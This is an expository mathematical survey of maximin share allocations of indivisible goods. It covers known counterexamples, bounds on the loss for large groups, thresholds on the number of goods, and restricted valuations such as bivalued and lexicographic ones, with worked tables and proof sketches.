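Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang published the first counterexample in 2014. In Kurokawa and colleagues' version, three agents divide twelve goods, each marked with a different number. The numbers are arranged in a grid of three rows and four columns, and each row sums to 55. They can also be split in two other ways into three groups of four that each sum to 55. The table assigns each agent one of these three partitions.

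| Agent | First bundle | Second bundle | Third bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rows of the grid) | 17, 25, 12, 1 | 2, 22, 3, 28 | 11, 0, 21, 23 |
| 2 | 17, 25, 2, 11 | 12, 22, 0, 21 | 1, 3, 28, 23 |
| 3 | 17, 12, 3, 23 | 25, 2, 28, 0 | 1, 22, 11, 21 |

No other four of these numbers add up to 55, and any two bundles from different lines of the table have a good in common. The three lines are therefore the only ways to split the goods into three groups of four that each add up to 55.

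Each agent values a good at 1,000,000 plus 1,000 times its number, except in her first bundle, where she adds 3 to the good marked 17 and subtracts 1 from each of the other three. These changes cancel out, so each bundle in her row of the table is worth 4,055,000 to her. This is exactly a third of her total, so it is her maximin share.

Every agent needs at least four goods, since three are worth little more than 3,000,000. There are only twelve goods, so each agent gets exactly four. The numbers in each agent's bundle must add up to at least 55, since a bundle with a sum of 54 is worth at most 4,054,003. All the numbers add up to 165, so each of the three bundles must sum to exactly 55, and only the three partitions in the table remain.

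Suppose the agents use agent 1's partition. Her second and third bundles each contain a good that agent 2 has marked down and a good that agent 3 has marked down, and neither contains the good marked 17. Agents 2 and 3 therefore accept only the first bundle, which only one of them can get. The other two partitions fail in the same way, because in each of them two agents need the bundle with the good marked 17.

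The unlucky agent gets 4,054,999, which is 1 less than her share. Feige and colleagues say that better constants in the same construction would raise the loss to around one part in a thousand.

### Four or more agents

For larger groups, Kurokawa and colleagues use a square grid in which every row and every column has the same total. Some agents have the rows as their MMS partition, and the others have the columns. Feige and colleagues found a version with much smaller numbers. For four agents, it has thirteen goods, placed as follows, with the other cells empty.

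| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 4 | | 7 |
| Row 3 | 6 | | 4 | 7 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every row and column adds to 17. Each agent's values start at four times these numbers. Two agents, the row agents, then subtract 1 from each of the three goods marked 5 and add 3 to the corner good marked 2. The other two, the column agents, subtract 1 from each of the goods marked 1, 7 and 7 and add 3 to the same corner good. Each row is worth 68 to a row agent and each column is worth 68 to a column agent, so all four shares are 68.

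A bundle whose grid numbers add up to 16 or less is worth at most 4 × 16 + 3 = 67 to anyone. The grid numbers total 68, so everyone can get a full share only if each bundle adds up to exactly 17. Since 17 is odd, each bundle needs an odd number of odd goods. There are six odd goods, so one bundle has three of them and the others have one each.

If the three goods marked 5 are in the same bundle, only the corner good can bring that bundle to 17. The four goods of the last column are then in four different bundles. At most one column agent holds the corner good, so the other holds a good that she has marked down and gets 67. If the goods marked 1, 7 and 7 are in the same bundle, a row agent gets 67 for the same reason.

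The three odd goods might also come from both groups. If their bundle does not include the corner good, each kind of agent has marked down at least one good in it, so it is worth at most 67 to any agent. If it does include the corner good, the only such bundle with a sum of 17 is 5, 5, 1, 2 and 4. Each good marked 8 must then be combined with remaining goods that add up to 9, but only one combination, 5 and 4, does. Every allocation therefore gives at least one agent a bundle they value at 67 or less.

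Similar grids show that full shares can be impossible for any larger number of agents, n. They need at most 3n + 3 goods, and in every allocation some agent falls short by at least 1/n⁴ of their share. In the construction of Kurokawa and colleagues, this shortfall shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Nine goods and a loss of one fortieth

Feige and colleagues also found the smallest possible counterexample, which has three agents and nine goods arranged in a three-by-three square. The row agent's MMS partition consists of the rows, and the column agent's consists of the columns. The third agent, whom they call unbalanced, has an MMS partition with bundles of two, three and four goods.

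| Good | Position | Row agent | Column agent | Unbalanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | row 1, column 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ | row 1, column 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| e₃ | row 1, column 3 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| e₄ | row 2, column 1 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| e₅ | row 2, column 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| e₆ | row 2, column 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| e₇ | row 3, column 1 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| e₈ | row 3, column 2 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
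| e₉ | row 3, column 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agents' values for any one good differ by at most 1. Each agent's values add up to 120, and each agent can divide the goods into three bundles worth 40 each, so every agent's maximin share is 40. The unbalanced agent's bundles are {e₂, e₄}, {e₃, e₅, e₇} and {e₁, e₆, e₈, e₉}. The next table gives each agent's value for every bundle in these three partitions.

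| Partition | Row agent | Column agent | Unbalanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Columns | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
| Two, three and four goods | 42, 39, 39 | 42, 39, 39 | 40, 40, 40 |

In each line, two agents accept only the bundle worth 42, so one of them gets 39.

Every other partition can be ruled out by giving each good the highest value any of the three agents has for it. These values add up to 122. In an exact MMS allocation, the values in each bundle must total at least 40, so no bundle can total more than 122 − 80 = 42. No single good is worth 40, and the only pair worth between 40 and 42 is e₂ and e₄, with 16 + 26 = 42. The other two bundles must then total exactly 40 each. The bundle containing e₃, which is worth 23, can total 40 only if its other goods are e₅ and e₇, which produces the unbalanced agent's partition.

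If no bundle is a pair, each bundle has three goods. The bundle containing e₉ can total between 40 and 42 only if it is e₉'s row or column, both of which total 42. The other two bundles must again total exactly 40 each. The bundle containing e₄, which has a value of 26, can total 40 only if it is e₄'s row or column. The only possible partitions are therefore the rows and the columns, and the table shows that both fail. Every allocation leaves some agent with at most 39/40 of her share.

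With nine goods and three agents, no example is worse than this one. To prove it, Feige and colleagues first showed that in any counterexample, the agents' MMS partitions can fit together in only two ways. They split these two cases into finitely many classes, each described by linear inequalities on the values, and had a computer find the largest possible loss in each class. If each agent's values are whole numbers that add up to at most 119, an exact MMS allocation of the nine goods always exists.

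Hsu (2022), in *An Improved Lower Bound for Maximin Share Allocations of Goods*, independently found another counterexample with three agents and nine goods. Hsu's program listed the possible MMS partitions and discarded every triple that met a simple condition guaranteeing an exact allocation. Hsu then took one of the remaining triples and chose values that made each agent's bundles equally valuable to that agent. All three agents in the example rank the nine goods in the same order, so full shares can be impossible even when agents agree on which of any two goods is better.

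### Four agents lose more

Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, doubled the known loss using an example with four agents and eleven goods. Two agents have the values in the first row of this table, and the other two have those in the second.

| Agents | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
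| First pair | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Second pair | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Both lines add up to 84, and every agent's share is 21. The first pair can form the bundles abc, def, ghi and jk, each worth 21 to them. The second pair values these bundles at 20, 20, 20 and 24, so both of its members need jk. The second pair can form dgj, aek, bh and cfi, each worth 21 to them, but the first pair values these at 20, 20, 24 and 20. A computer check of all 4¹¹ allocations, about 4.2 million, confirmed that none gives every agent more than 20.

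No method can therefore guarantee every additive agent more than 20/21 (about 95.2 percent) of their maximin share in every case. The best known guarantee that holds for any number of agents is 7/9 (about 77.8 percent), so the true limit lies between the two.

This example does not extend to larger groups in an obvious way. Suppose a fifth agent joins the first pair and brings a good worth 21 to everyone. The arbitrator can give that good to one of the second pair, which leaves three agents with one valuation and one agent with another. Cut-and-choose with one chooser then gives all four their full shares. For the same reason, the grids for n agents have to grow with n, which makes their losses smaller.

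### Many agents with different types

For large n, Ezra and Garbuz use a construction in which every agent has a different valuation. All agents assign nearly the same value to each good, and this common part determines how the goods must be grouped into bundles. Small individual corrections then bring two agents into conflict.

Let k = 8⌈log₂ n⌉. There are 2k labels, numbered from 0 and arranged in k pairs, and an agent's type consists of one label from each pair. With eight labels, for example, {0, 3, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 7} would be possible types. The types come from an error-correcting code, a set of strings in which any two differ in many places. Here, any two agents' types differ in at least a quarter of the pairs. The labels also add up to the same total in every type. When n is at least 65,536, there are enough such types to give every agent a different one.

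An agent's value for a good is three times its common weight plus her correction. The table lists the n + 5k goods. Kinds X, Y and Z each have one good per label, and the weight xⱼ increases with the label j.

| Kind of good | Number of goods | Common weight | Agent's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | n − 2k − 2 | T | 0 |
| Z | 2k | T − H | +1 |
| G | k | H | −1 |
| X | 2k | xⱼ | −1 if j is outside her type, otherwise 0 |
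| Y | 2k | H − xⱼ | +1 if j is in her type, otherwise 0 |
| P | 1 | T − U | 0 |
| Q | 1 | T − kH + U | −k |

Here H is 17k² and T is 68k³. U is the sum of the weights xⱼ over the labels in a type, and this sum is the same for every type.

Each agent can divide the goods into n bundles worth exactly 3T each. She makes each D good its own bundle. For each label in her type, she bundles the Z good with that label with a G good. For each label outside her type, she bundles the X, Y and Z goods with that label. She then bundles the X goods of her type with P and the Y goods of her type with Q. Every bundle has weight T, and the corrections in each bundle add up to 0. For example, Q's correction of −k cancels the +1 on each of the k Y goods in its bundle. Since 3T is also her proportional share, her maximin share is 3T.

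Now suppose an allocation gives every agent at least 3T − k/24. The D goods, the Z goods, P and Q are n heavy goods in total, and a bundle without any of them is far too small, so each agent gets exactly one. All weights are multiples of k. A bundle that weighs less than T therefore loses at least 3k in value, and its corrections can add back at most k + 1. Every bundle must weigh exactly T. A D good must then be alone, and a Z good must be bundled with either a G good or an X and a Y that have the same label.

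The agent who receives Q starts with a correction of −k, so she needs almost all the Y goods of her type to offset it. The X partners of those Y goods cannot go with Z goods, because an X good can join a Z good only along with its own Y. Few of them fit in the bundle with Q, because the Y goods there take up nearly all the available weight. Most must therefore go to the agent who receives P, who loses 1 for every X good outside her own type and so can take only a few of those.

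At most 5k/24 of the labels in the type of Q's owner can therefore be missing from the type of P's owner. But any two types differ in at least k/4, or 6k/24, of their labels. So no such allocation exists, and in every allocation someone falls short by more than k/24.

The shortfall is more than 1/(4896k²) of the share, which is of order 1/(log n)². With 65,536 agents, this bound is about one part in 80 million, which is tiny but still more than 10¹¹ times the earlier bound of 1/n⁴. No guarantee within 1/n of the full share, or even within 1/n^0.01, can hold for every large n.

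### Does the loss disappear in large groups?

Feige and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the worst possible loss tends to zero as the number of agents grows. Ezra and Garbuz still described the question as open in September 2026. In November 2026, Feige and Grinberg (*Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*) and Lin, Liu and colleagues (*(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*) independently proved that the loss does tend to zero. For every ε > 0, there is a number of agents beyond which a (1 − ε)-MMS allocation always exists, however many goods there are.

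Feige and Grinberg's proof is easiest to follow when no good is very small compared with an agent's share and the goods come in a fixed number of types, with goods of the same type interchangeable for every agent. At least half the agents have a valuation u, and the rest have a valuation v. Given an MMS partition for each valuation, Feige and Grinberg show how to sort the bundles of both partitions into small blocks. Each block in one partition has a partner in the other with the same number of bundles and the same number of goods of each type.

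The goods in a block can therefore form bundles for either kind of agent. The arbitrator starts from the partition for u and rearranges one block after another into bundles for v, until the number of agents with valuation v who still need a bundle is smaller than the number of bundles in the largest block. These agents take their favorites among the bundles that were not rearranged. The size of the blocks does not depend on n, so if n is large, enough of those bundles are acceptable to them by averaging. The agents with valuation u take the other unrearranged bundles, and everyone gets a full share.

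When agents have many different valuations, their blocks may overlap, and the full proof uses linear programming to choose among them. It also rounds the values down to a limited number of levels, so each agent loses a small fraction of her share. Because of this rounding and the treatment of small goods, the general theorem guarantees 1 − ε of the share instead of all of it.

Lin and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed ε and bound how fast the loss shrinks. The worst loss is at most of order (log log n / log n)^(1/8), and Ezra and Garbuz's examples show that it is at least of order 1/(log n)². The true rate between these bounds is unknown. Even ignoring its unspecified constant factor, the upper bound drops below 1/10 only when n has more than 900 million digits, so it gives no practical assurance for groups of realistic size.

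### How few goods are enough for failure?

Whether an exact MMS allocation exists can depend on the number of goods as well as the number of agents. If there are no more goods than agents, handing out all the goods with at most one per agent produces an exact MMS allocation. With a few more goods than agents, two simplifications still settle many cases.

The first is due to Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître, who proved that it is enough to study ordered instances, in which all agents rank the goods in the same order. To turn any instance into an ordered one, sort each agent's values so that her highest value goes to good 1, her next highest to good 2, and so on. Her maximin share stays the same. Suppose the sorted instance has an exact MMS allocation. In the original instance, let the agents pick goods one at a time, with the owner of good j in the sorted instance picking at turn j. At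 least one of her j best goods is still available, so her pick is worth at least as much to her as good j was in the sorted instance. The original instance therefore has an exact MMS allocation too, so the hardest cases are those in which all agents agree on the ranking.

The other simplification, a valid reduction, gives one agent a satisfactory bundle and removes both without lowering anyone else's share. This is always possible when a single good satisfies an agent. Each remaining agent can take the bundle containing that good in her MMS partition and move its other goods to another bundle, which leaves her n − 1 bundles each worth at least her share.

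Feige and colleagues and Hsu used these two steps to prove that n agents with at most n + 5 goods always have an exact MMS allocation. With fewer than 2n goods, some bundle in an MMS partition contains at most one good, so a reduction is possible. Each reduction removes one agent and one good, so the difference between them stays at 5. At worst, this leaves five agents with ten goods, four with nine or three with eight.

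With five agents and ten goods, if no agent values any single good at their maximin share (MMS) or more, everyone's MMS partition consists of five pairs. Hsu shows that one partition then suits all the agents, pairing the best good with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Feige and colleagues settled the other two cases by hand, and Hsu settled them by computer.

The threshold for three agents is therefore exactly eight goods, since nine can fail. The bound n + 5 is the best that holds for every n, but only because of the three-agent case. *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees* (Hummel, 2023) proves that n + 6 goods are always safe for any other number of agents, and that n + 7 are safe for eight or more. Ten goods are therefore safe for four agents, and Ezra and Garbuz's counterexample has eleven, so the threshold for four agents is exactly ten.

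More generally, Hummel showed that full shares are always possible with n + c goods, for any fixed c, once n is at least 0.6597^c · c!. For c = 10, that is about 57,000 agents. A simpler argument by Hummel, which needs more agents, shows why a large group helps. In an ordered instance with n + c goods, where c is smaller than n, each agent has an MMS partition in which each of the n − c best goods is a bundle by itself. The other 2c goods form c bundles. The number of ways to form those bundles depends on c but not on n, so in a large enough group, c − 1 agents must have the same c bundles.

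The arbitrator gives the n − c best goods to n − c of the other agents, each of whom would accept any one of them. One more agent then picks her favorite of the c shared bundles, and an averaging argument shows that she finds it acceptable. The c − 1 agents who share those bundles take one each of those that remain. For c = 6, this argument works only with more than five million agents, whereas Hummel's case analysis covers every group of four or more.

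Hummel's bound lets c grow slightly more slowly than log n. In Feige's theorem of October 2026, c grows in proportion to log n, but the theorem also covers non-additive valuations. Instances with these valuations cannot be reduced to ordered ones, so the proof has to allow agents to disagree about which goods are best.

A good is large for an agent if it is worth her full share by itself. With n agents and n + c goods, each agent has at most 2c goods that are not large for her. Feige sets aside the goods that are large for no more than about half of the agents. There are at most 5c of these, because each is not large for about half of the agents or more, and there are at most 2cn pairs of an agent and a good that is not large for her. Every remaining good is large for more than half of the agents, and nearly all of the remaining goods are large for each agent. Hall's theorem, a standard test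 for whether everyone in a group can be matched with a different partner, then shows that if a group has no more agents than there are remaining goods, each agent in it can get a different good that is large for her.

If Feige has set aside at most c goods, enough others remain for every agent. If he has set aside k > c goods, the remaining n + c − k goods are enough for all but k − c agents, and he can choose which agents those are. Every agent can divide the k goods into k − c acceptable bundles, because the other goods lie in at most n + c − k of the n bundles in her MMS partition.

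Feige first gives away any of the k goods that a remaining agent accepts alone. At most 2c goods then matter, and these have at most 4^c subsets. If n is large compared with 4^c, many agents must accept some of the same bundles, and Feige proves that the arbitrator can then find the right number of agents who accept disjoint bundles. This rough count shows that full shares are always possible with about ½ log₂ n extra goods. A finer count gives the constant of about 0.93 in his theorem, and slightly more than 1 for additive valuations.

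In the other direction, Ezra and Garbuz construct an instance with n + 40 log₂ n goods, rounding the logarithm up, in which no allocation gives every agent a full share. For 65,536 agents, that is 66,176 goods, 640 more than the number of agents, whereas the grids of Feige and colleagues need about 196,600. The threshold is therefore n + Θ(log n), so the largest number of extra goods for which full shares always exist lies between two constant multiples of log n. The same holds when valuations need not be additive, with Feige's submodular examples giving the upper limit, so additivity can change only the constant.

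### How often do full shares fail?

Most real divisions have more goods than these thresholds cover. Hummel notes that groups using Spliddit are small and typically divide a few times as many goods as they have members. Above these thresholds, whether an exact MMS allocation exists depends on how the people value the goods.

Failures are hard to find by chance. Bouveret and Lemaître drew values from several distributions, and every trial had an exact MMS allocation. Large automated searches by Kurokawa and colleagues and by other groups also found no counterexample before the grid of twelve goods.

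A result about random values supports this experience. *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* (2015) considers n agents whose values for each good are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agents take turns picking their favorite remaining good. If there are at least 2n goods, the probability that every agent gets her proportional share, and therefore her maximin share, approaches 1 as n grows. With exactly 2n goods, the proportional share is close to 1, because the values average ½. Each agent makes her first pick from more than n goods, so that good is probably worth almost 1 to her, and her second pick usually makes up the difference.

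*Groupwise Maximin Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Barman, Biswas and colleagues, 2017) tests a stricter requirement. For every subgroup that an agent belongs to, her bundle must be worth at least the maximin share she would have if that subgroup divided only the goods its members received. Allocations that meet this requirement existed in a large set of random instances. The paper also cites a 2016 proof by Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang that, when values are random, allocations giving every agent her full ordinary maximin share exist with high probability.

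Agents with independent random values usually have different favorites, so most of them can get more than an equal part of the total. In the counterexamples, the agents value every good almost identically, which leaves little to gain from trading. Each of these agents can also split the goods into bundles of exactly equal value, so her maximin share is as high as an additive valuation allows. In the example with nine goods, giving each good to the agent who values it most would produce a total value of only 122, while the three agents' shares add up to 120.

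The valuations of people dividing an estate may agree more often than randomly generated ones do. Citing earlier work, Hsu reports that 95.63 percent of 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit allowed exact MMS allocations, and that the others allowed very close approximations.

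## Which restricted additive valuations always allow full shares?

The known counterexamples depend on finely tuned values, but people seldom describe their preferences so precisely. An arbitrator might ask each person only which goods she prefers, or have her sort the goods into a few classes. For many such coarse valuations, an exact MMS allocation always exists. Limiting the number of different values does not guarantee this by itself, since no agent in Ezra and Garbuz's counterexample with eleven goods uses more than eight, and existence also depends on how the values relate to one another.

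### Picking goods in rank order

All the proofs start by reducing the problem to ordered instances, in which the arbitrator first hands out ranks instead of real goods. An agent's value for rank j is her value for her j-th best good. In *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, Bouveret and Lemaître (2014) then turn the ranks into real goods: at turn j, the owner of rank j picks her favorite remaining good. Each agent ends up with goods worth at least as much to her as her ranks.

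The next table shows this for two agents from an example by Bouveret and Lemaître.

| Agent | a | b | c | d | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Suppose the first agent owns ranks 1 and 4, worth 12 to her, and the second owns ranks 2 and 3, worth 14 to her. The first agent picks d, the second picks b and c, and the first takes a. The second agent gets exactly 14, the value of her ranks. The first gets 17 instead of 12, because a is worth 7 to her and rank 4 is worth only 2.

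*Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* points out that this method works for any target values, so it also converts allocations that give each agent a fraction of her share. Sorting reorders an agent's values without changing them, so if a class of valuations restricts only which values an agent may use, it is enough to study the ordered instances in that class.

An exact MMS allocation always exists when each agent ranks the goods and the arbitrator turns every ranking into values with the same list of scores, such as 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The agents may disagree completely about which good deserves the 7, but once each agent's values are sorted, they all have the same valuation, and agents with identical valuations always have an exact MMS allocation. With three agents and these six scores, everyone can get at least 7.

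### Values 0, 1 and 2

If an agent values each good at 0 or 1 and likes h of them, her maximin share is h/n, rounded down. Bouveret and Lemaître prove that all such agents get their shares by taking turns, each picking a good she likes while any remain. Before an agent's q-th turn, the agents have taken at most qn − 1 goods, so if she likes at least qn goods, one of them is still left. These valuations are also matroid-rank valuations, so Barman and Verma's theorem covers them.

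Taking turns can fail if some goods are worth 2. When two agents value three goods at 2, 1 and 1, each has a share of 2, but whoever picks second gets only 1. The arbitrator has to give one agent the good worth 2 and the other both remaining goods. Feige (2022), in *Maximin fair allocations with two item values*, cites an earlier proof that an exact MMS allocation always exists when all values are 0, 1 or 2. Feige then proves the same when every good is worth either a or b, where a and b are any two numbers shared by all agents.

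### One pair of values for everyone

Feige's proof uses valid reductions to remove one agent at a time, so the main task is to find a bundle whose removal does not lower any other agent's share.

Let a be the smaller value and b the larger. In an ordered instance, each agent values the first few goods at b and the rest at a. Feige chooses the agent who values the most goods at b. Since all agents use the same two values, nobody has a larger maximin share than she does. If her share is 0, everyone's share is 0 and any allocation works.

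Otherwise, the bundle with the fewest goods in her MMS partition has at most m/n goods. She is indifferent between goods of equal value, so she can swap them among her bundles until this one contains the last of her b-goods and the last of her a-goods. She receives that bundle.

If a second agent values some of the goods just removed at b, she and the first agent disagree only about goods in the removed bundle. Each of the other n − 1 bundles in the first agent's partition is therefore worth the same to both agents, and that value is at least the second agent's share.

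If she values all the removed goods at a, her MMS partition has a bundle with at least m/n goods, which is at least as many as the first agent took. She can break up that bundle and use its goods to replace any missing from her other n − 1 bundles. Each replacement is worth at least a, so none of those bundles loses value.

Feige shows that spreading the more valuable goods evenly can leave an agent without a full share. If two agents both value five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, each has a share of 6, and both can get it only if one of them takes both goods worth 3. Maximizing the product of the agents' values can also leave an agent without a full share. Suppose one agent values six goods at 3 each and another values them at 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Their shares are 9 and 11, so each needs at least three goods. But the product is largest, at 12 · 10 = 120, when the second agent gets only the two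 goods worth 5.

*Epistemic Pairwise Maximin Share* (2026) adapts Feige's algorithm to a stricter fairness standard for the same valuations. Feige's original algorithm can start from any MMS partition, but the stricter standard requires a more careful choice of starting partition.

### Strict priorities and whole-number ratios

When agents have different pairs of values, Feige's comparison of their shares no longer works. Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2022), in *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores*, allow different pairs but require the larger value to be a whole multiple of the smaller. They suggest asking each agent which goods she prefers and how many ordinary goods she would accept in place of a preferred one. Her answer would normally be a whole number.

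An MMS partition is easy to find when each distinct value divides the next larger one, a property that Ebadian and colleagues call factored. It is enough to go through the goods from most to least valuable, adding each one to the bundle with the lowest total. At every step, the totals of any two bundles are either equal or differ by at least the value of the next good. For values 12, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 and four bundles, the totals are 12, 9, 9 and 8, so the share is 8. The method can fail when the values are not factored. With values 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, where 2 does not divide 3, it produces two bundles worth 7 and 5, but the share is 6.

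The same method works for weakly lexicographic valuations, in which an agent sorts the goods into priority classes, values all goods in a class equally, and values each good more than all goods in lower classes combined. The next table gives an example with three agents and nine ranks.

| Agent | Values of ranks 1 to 9 | Maximin share | First bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81, 81, 81, 81, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 | 92 | ranks 1, 4 |
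| 2 | 81, 81, 81, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1 | 91 | ranks 1, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 729, 81, 81, 81, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 | 110 | rank 1 |

The method deals out the goods in rounds, one to each bundle, until a class runs out partway through a round. The bundles that received a good in that round are so far ahead in value that all the remaining goods go to the others. The first bundle therefore always consists of the goods ranked 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on, up to a stopping point that depends on the agent.

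Since these first bundles differ only in where they end, the shortest one lies inside all the others. The arbitrator gives it to its owner. Every other agent can discard her own first bundle and keep her remaining n − 1 bundles, which are still intact.

In the example, agent 3 gets rank 1. With two agents left, the method gives agent 1 ranks 2 and 4, worth 162 to her. Agent 2 gets everything else, worth 102, so all three have their full shares.

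An agent who values each preferred good at p times an ordinary one, where p is a whole number, also has an MMS partition with such a first bundle. If her preferred goods run out partway through a round, each bundle that did not get one receives p ordinary goods instead, which have the same total value, provided there are enough. Ordinary goods are interchangeable, so most of these replacements can come from the end of the ranking. The first bundle again contains evenly spaced ranks, and the arbitrator can give the shortest first bundle to the agent whose partition contains it.

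### Any two values for each agent

Ebadian and colleagues left open whether the ratio between an agent's two values has to be a whole number. In August 2026, Zhang proved in *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations* that an exact MMS allocation exists whatever two values each agent has. Until then, the best guarantee for these agents was 7/9 of their maximin share, which holds for all additive valuations.

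Instead of removing one bundle at a time, Zhang first decides how many preferred goods each agent should get. Scale agent i's values so that an ordinary good is worth 1 and a preferred good is worth pᵢ > 1, and let μᵢ be her maximin share on this scale. In the ordered instance, she prefers the first θᵢ goods. Number the agents so that θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₙ. If agent i has a quota of r preferred goods, she reaches her share with a total of

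fᵢ(r) = r + ⌈max {μᵢ − r · pᵢ, 0}⌉

goods, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Zhang calls fᵢ her demand function. The table gives the demands of two kinds of agent when two people divide five goods.

| Quota of preferred goods | Goods needed, values 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 (share 6) | Goods needed, values 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 (share 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Quotas r₁, …, rₙ lead to an exact MMS allocation if they meet two conditions:

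1. r₁ + … + rₖ ≤ θₖ for every k from 1 to n.
2. f₁(r₁) + … + fₙ(rₙ) ≤ m.

The agents take their preferred goods in order, starting with agent 1. When agent k's turn comes, the earlier agents have taken r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ goods, all of which she prefers too. By the first condition, at least rₖ of her preferred goods remain. By the second condition, enough goods are then left to bring every agent up to her own total.

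If both agents in the example have the values 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, quotas of 1 each require six goods, one more than there are, while quotas of 2 and 0 require five. If the second agent instead has the values 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, quotas of 1 each work. The first agent gets goods worth 3, 2 and 2, and the second gets goods worth 5 and 2, so each bundle is worth 7 to its owner.

To find suitable quotas in general, Zhang constructs n candidate lists of quotas at once. They form the columns of a table with one row per agent, and agent i's quotas add up to θᵢ across her row. The n bundles in her MMS partition also contain θᵢ preferred goods in total, and a bundle with r of them has at least fᵢ(r) goods. If she took her quotas from those bundles, her demands would add up to at most m across the row. All n agents together would then need at most nm goods, an average of at most m per column, as the second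 condition requires. But too many agents might have high quotas in the same column, which would violate the first condition.

Giving agent i the same quota, θᵢ/n, in every column satisfies the first condition, but these quotas may be fractions. Zhang therefore defines a relaxed demand, gᵢ(r), that also accepts fractional quotas. Its graph is the path of a string stretched tightly beneath the points (r, fᵢ(r)). For the agent with values 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the points at quotas 0, 1 and 2 have heights 3, 3 and 2, so the string runs straight from the first point to the last and has height 2.5 at a quota of 1.

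The string is convex, so its height at the average quota θᵢ/n is at most the average demand over the agent's MMS partition, and that average is at most m/n. The relaxed demands in the whole table therefore add up to at most nm.

Zhang then shifts quotas between columns to make most of them whole numbers. Each agent's quotas must stay on the straight piece of her string that contains θᵢ/n, or all stay at θᵢ/n if the string bends there. If they do, and still add up to θᵢ, her total relaxed demand does not change. At both ends of the piece, the quota is a whole number and relaxed demand equals true demand.

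A further rule protects the first condition. In each column, the ratios rᵢ/θᵢ must keep the sum they had in the equal table, which is at most 1. Agents with no preferred goods have quota 0 and drop out of the sum. Since θᵢ ≤ θₖ whenever i ≤ k,

r₁ + … + rₖ ≤ θₖ · (r₁/θ₁ + … + rₖ/θₖ) ≤ θₖ.

Zhang reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro suggested this system of row and column constraints.

Zhang picks a corner of the set of tables that satisfy these constraints, meaning a table that is not the midpoint of two others in the set. An agent and a column are linked when her quota there is strictly between the ends of her straight piece. If some links formed a loop, one could alternately raise and lower the quotas around it by small amounts, or do the reverse, and the table would be the midpoint of the two results. So there are no loops, and if s agents have links, there are at most s + n − 1 links.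 All the other quotas are whole numbers, where relaxed and true demand are equal.

For two agents with values 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, a corner gives one agent quotas of 2 and 0 and the other quotas of 0 and 2. Each column then works without changes.

In general, Zhang uses a network-flow argument to round the linked quotas up or down while preserving every row total and the first condition. At each linked quota, true demand exceeds relaxed demand by less than 1. An agent with L > 0 links therefore has total demand below m + L across her row, and since this total is a whole number, it is at most m + L − 1.

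Each of the s agents with links saves 1 in this way, so the total demand is at most nm plus the number of links minus s, which is at most nm + n − 1. If every column required at least m + 1 goods, the total would be at least nm + n. So at least one column requires at most m goods, and its quotas give everyone her full share.

The construction runs in polynomial time. If an agent values ordinary goods at 0, Zhang first assigns those goods a positive value so small that all of them together are worth less than one preferred good. A symmetric proof covers chores, which are items agents prefer to avoid.

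### A few low values beneath many priorities

In October 2026, Teh (2026), in *Maximin Share Allocations Beyond Weakly Lexicographic Valuations*, combined strict priorities with ordinary trade-offs among less valuable goods. For example, an agent might value any computer above all the office supplies together, but still accept two pens worth 2 each in place of a notebook worth 4. After rescaling, her values for the lower goods must all come from one of these sets:

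- {0, 1, d, d + 1}, for a whole number d of at least 2
- {0, 1, 2, 2e}, for a whole number e of at least 2
- {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}

Above these goods she may have any number of classes. All goods in a class have the same value, which must be at least the total value of the goods she values less. For example, she might have two goods at each of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, which total 20, then two goods worth 20 each, two worth 60 each, two worth 180 each, and so on. An exact MMS allocation always exists, even if the agents differ in their lower sets, scales and classes.

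Teh's theorem covers the values 0, 1 and 2, whole-number ratios and weakly lexicographic valuations, but not all of Zhang's cases. It does not cover the agent with values 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, because the ratio of 5 to 2 fits none of the three sets and a good worth 5 is worth less than the three goods worth 2 combined.

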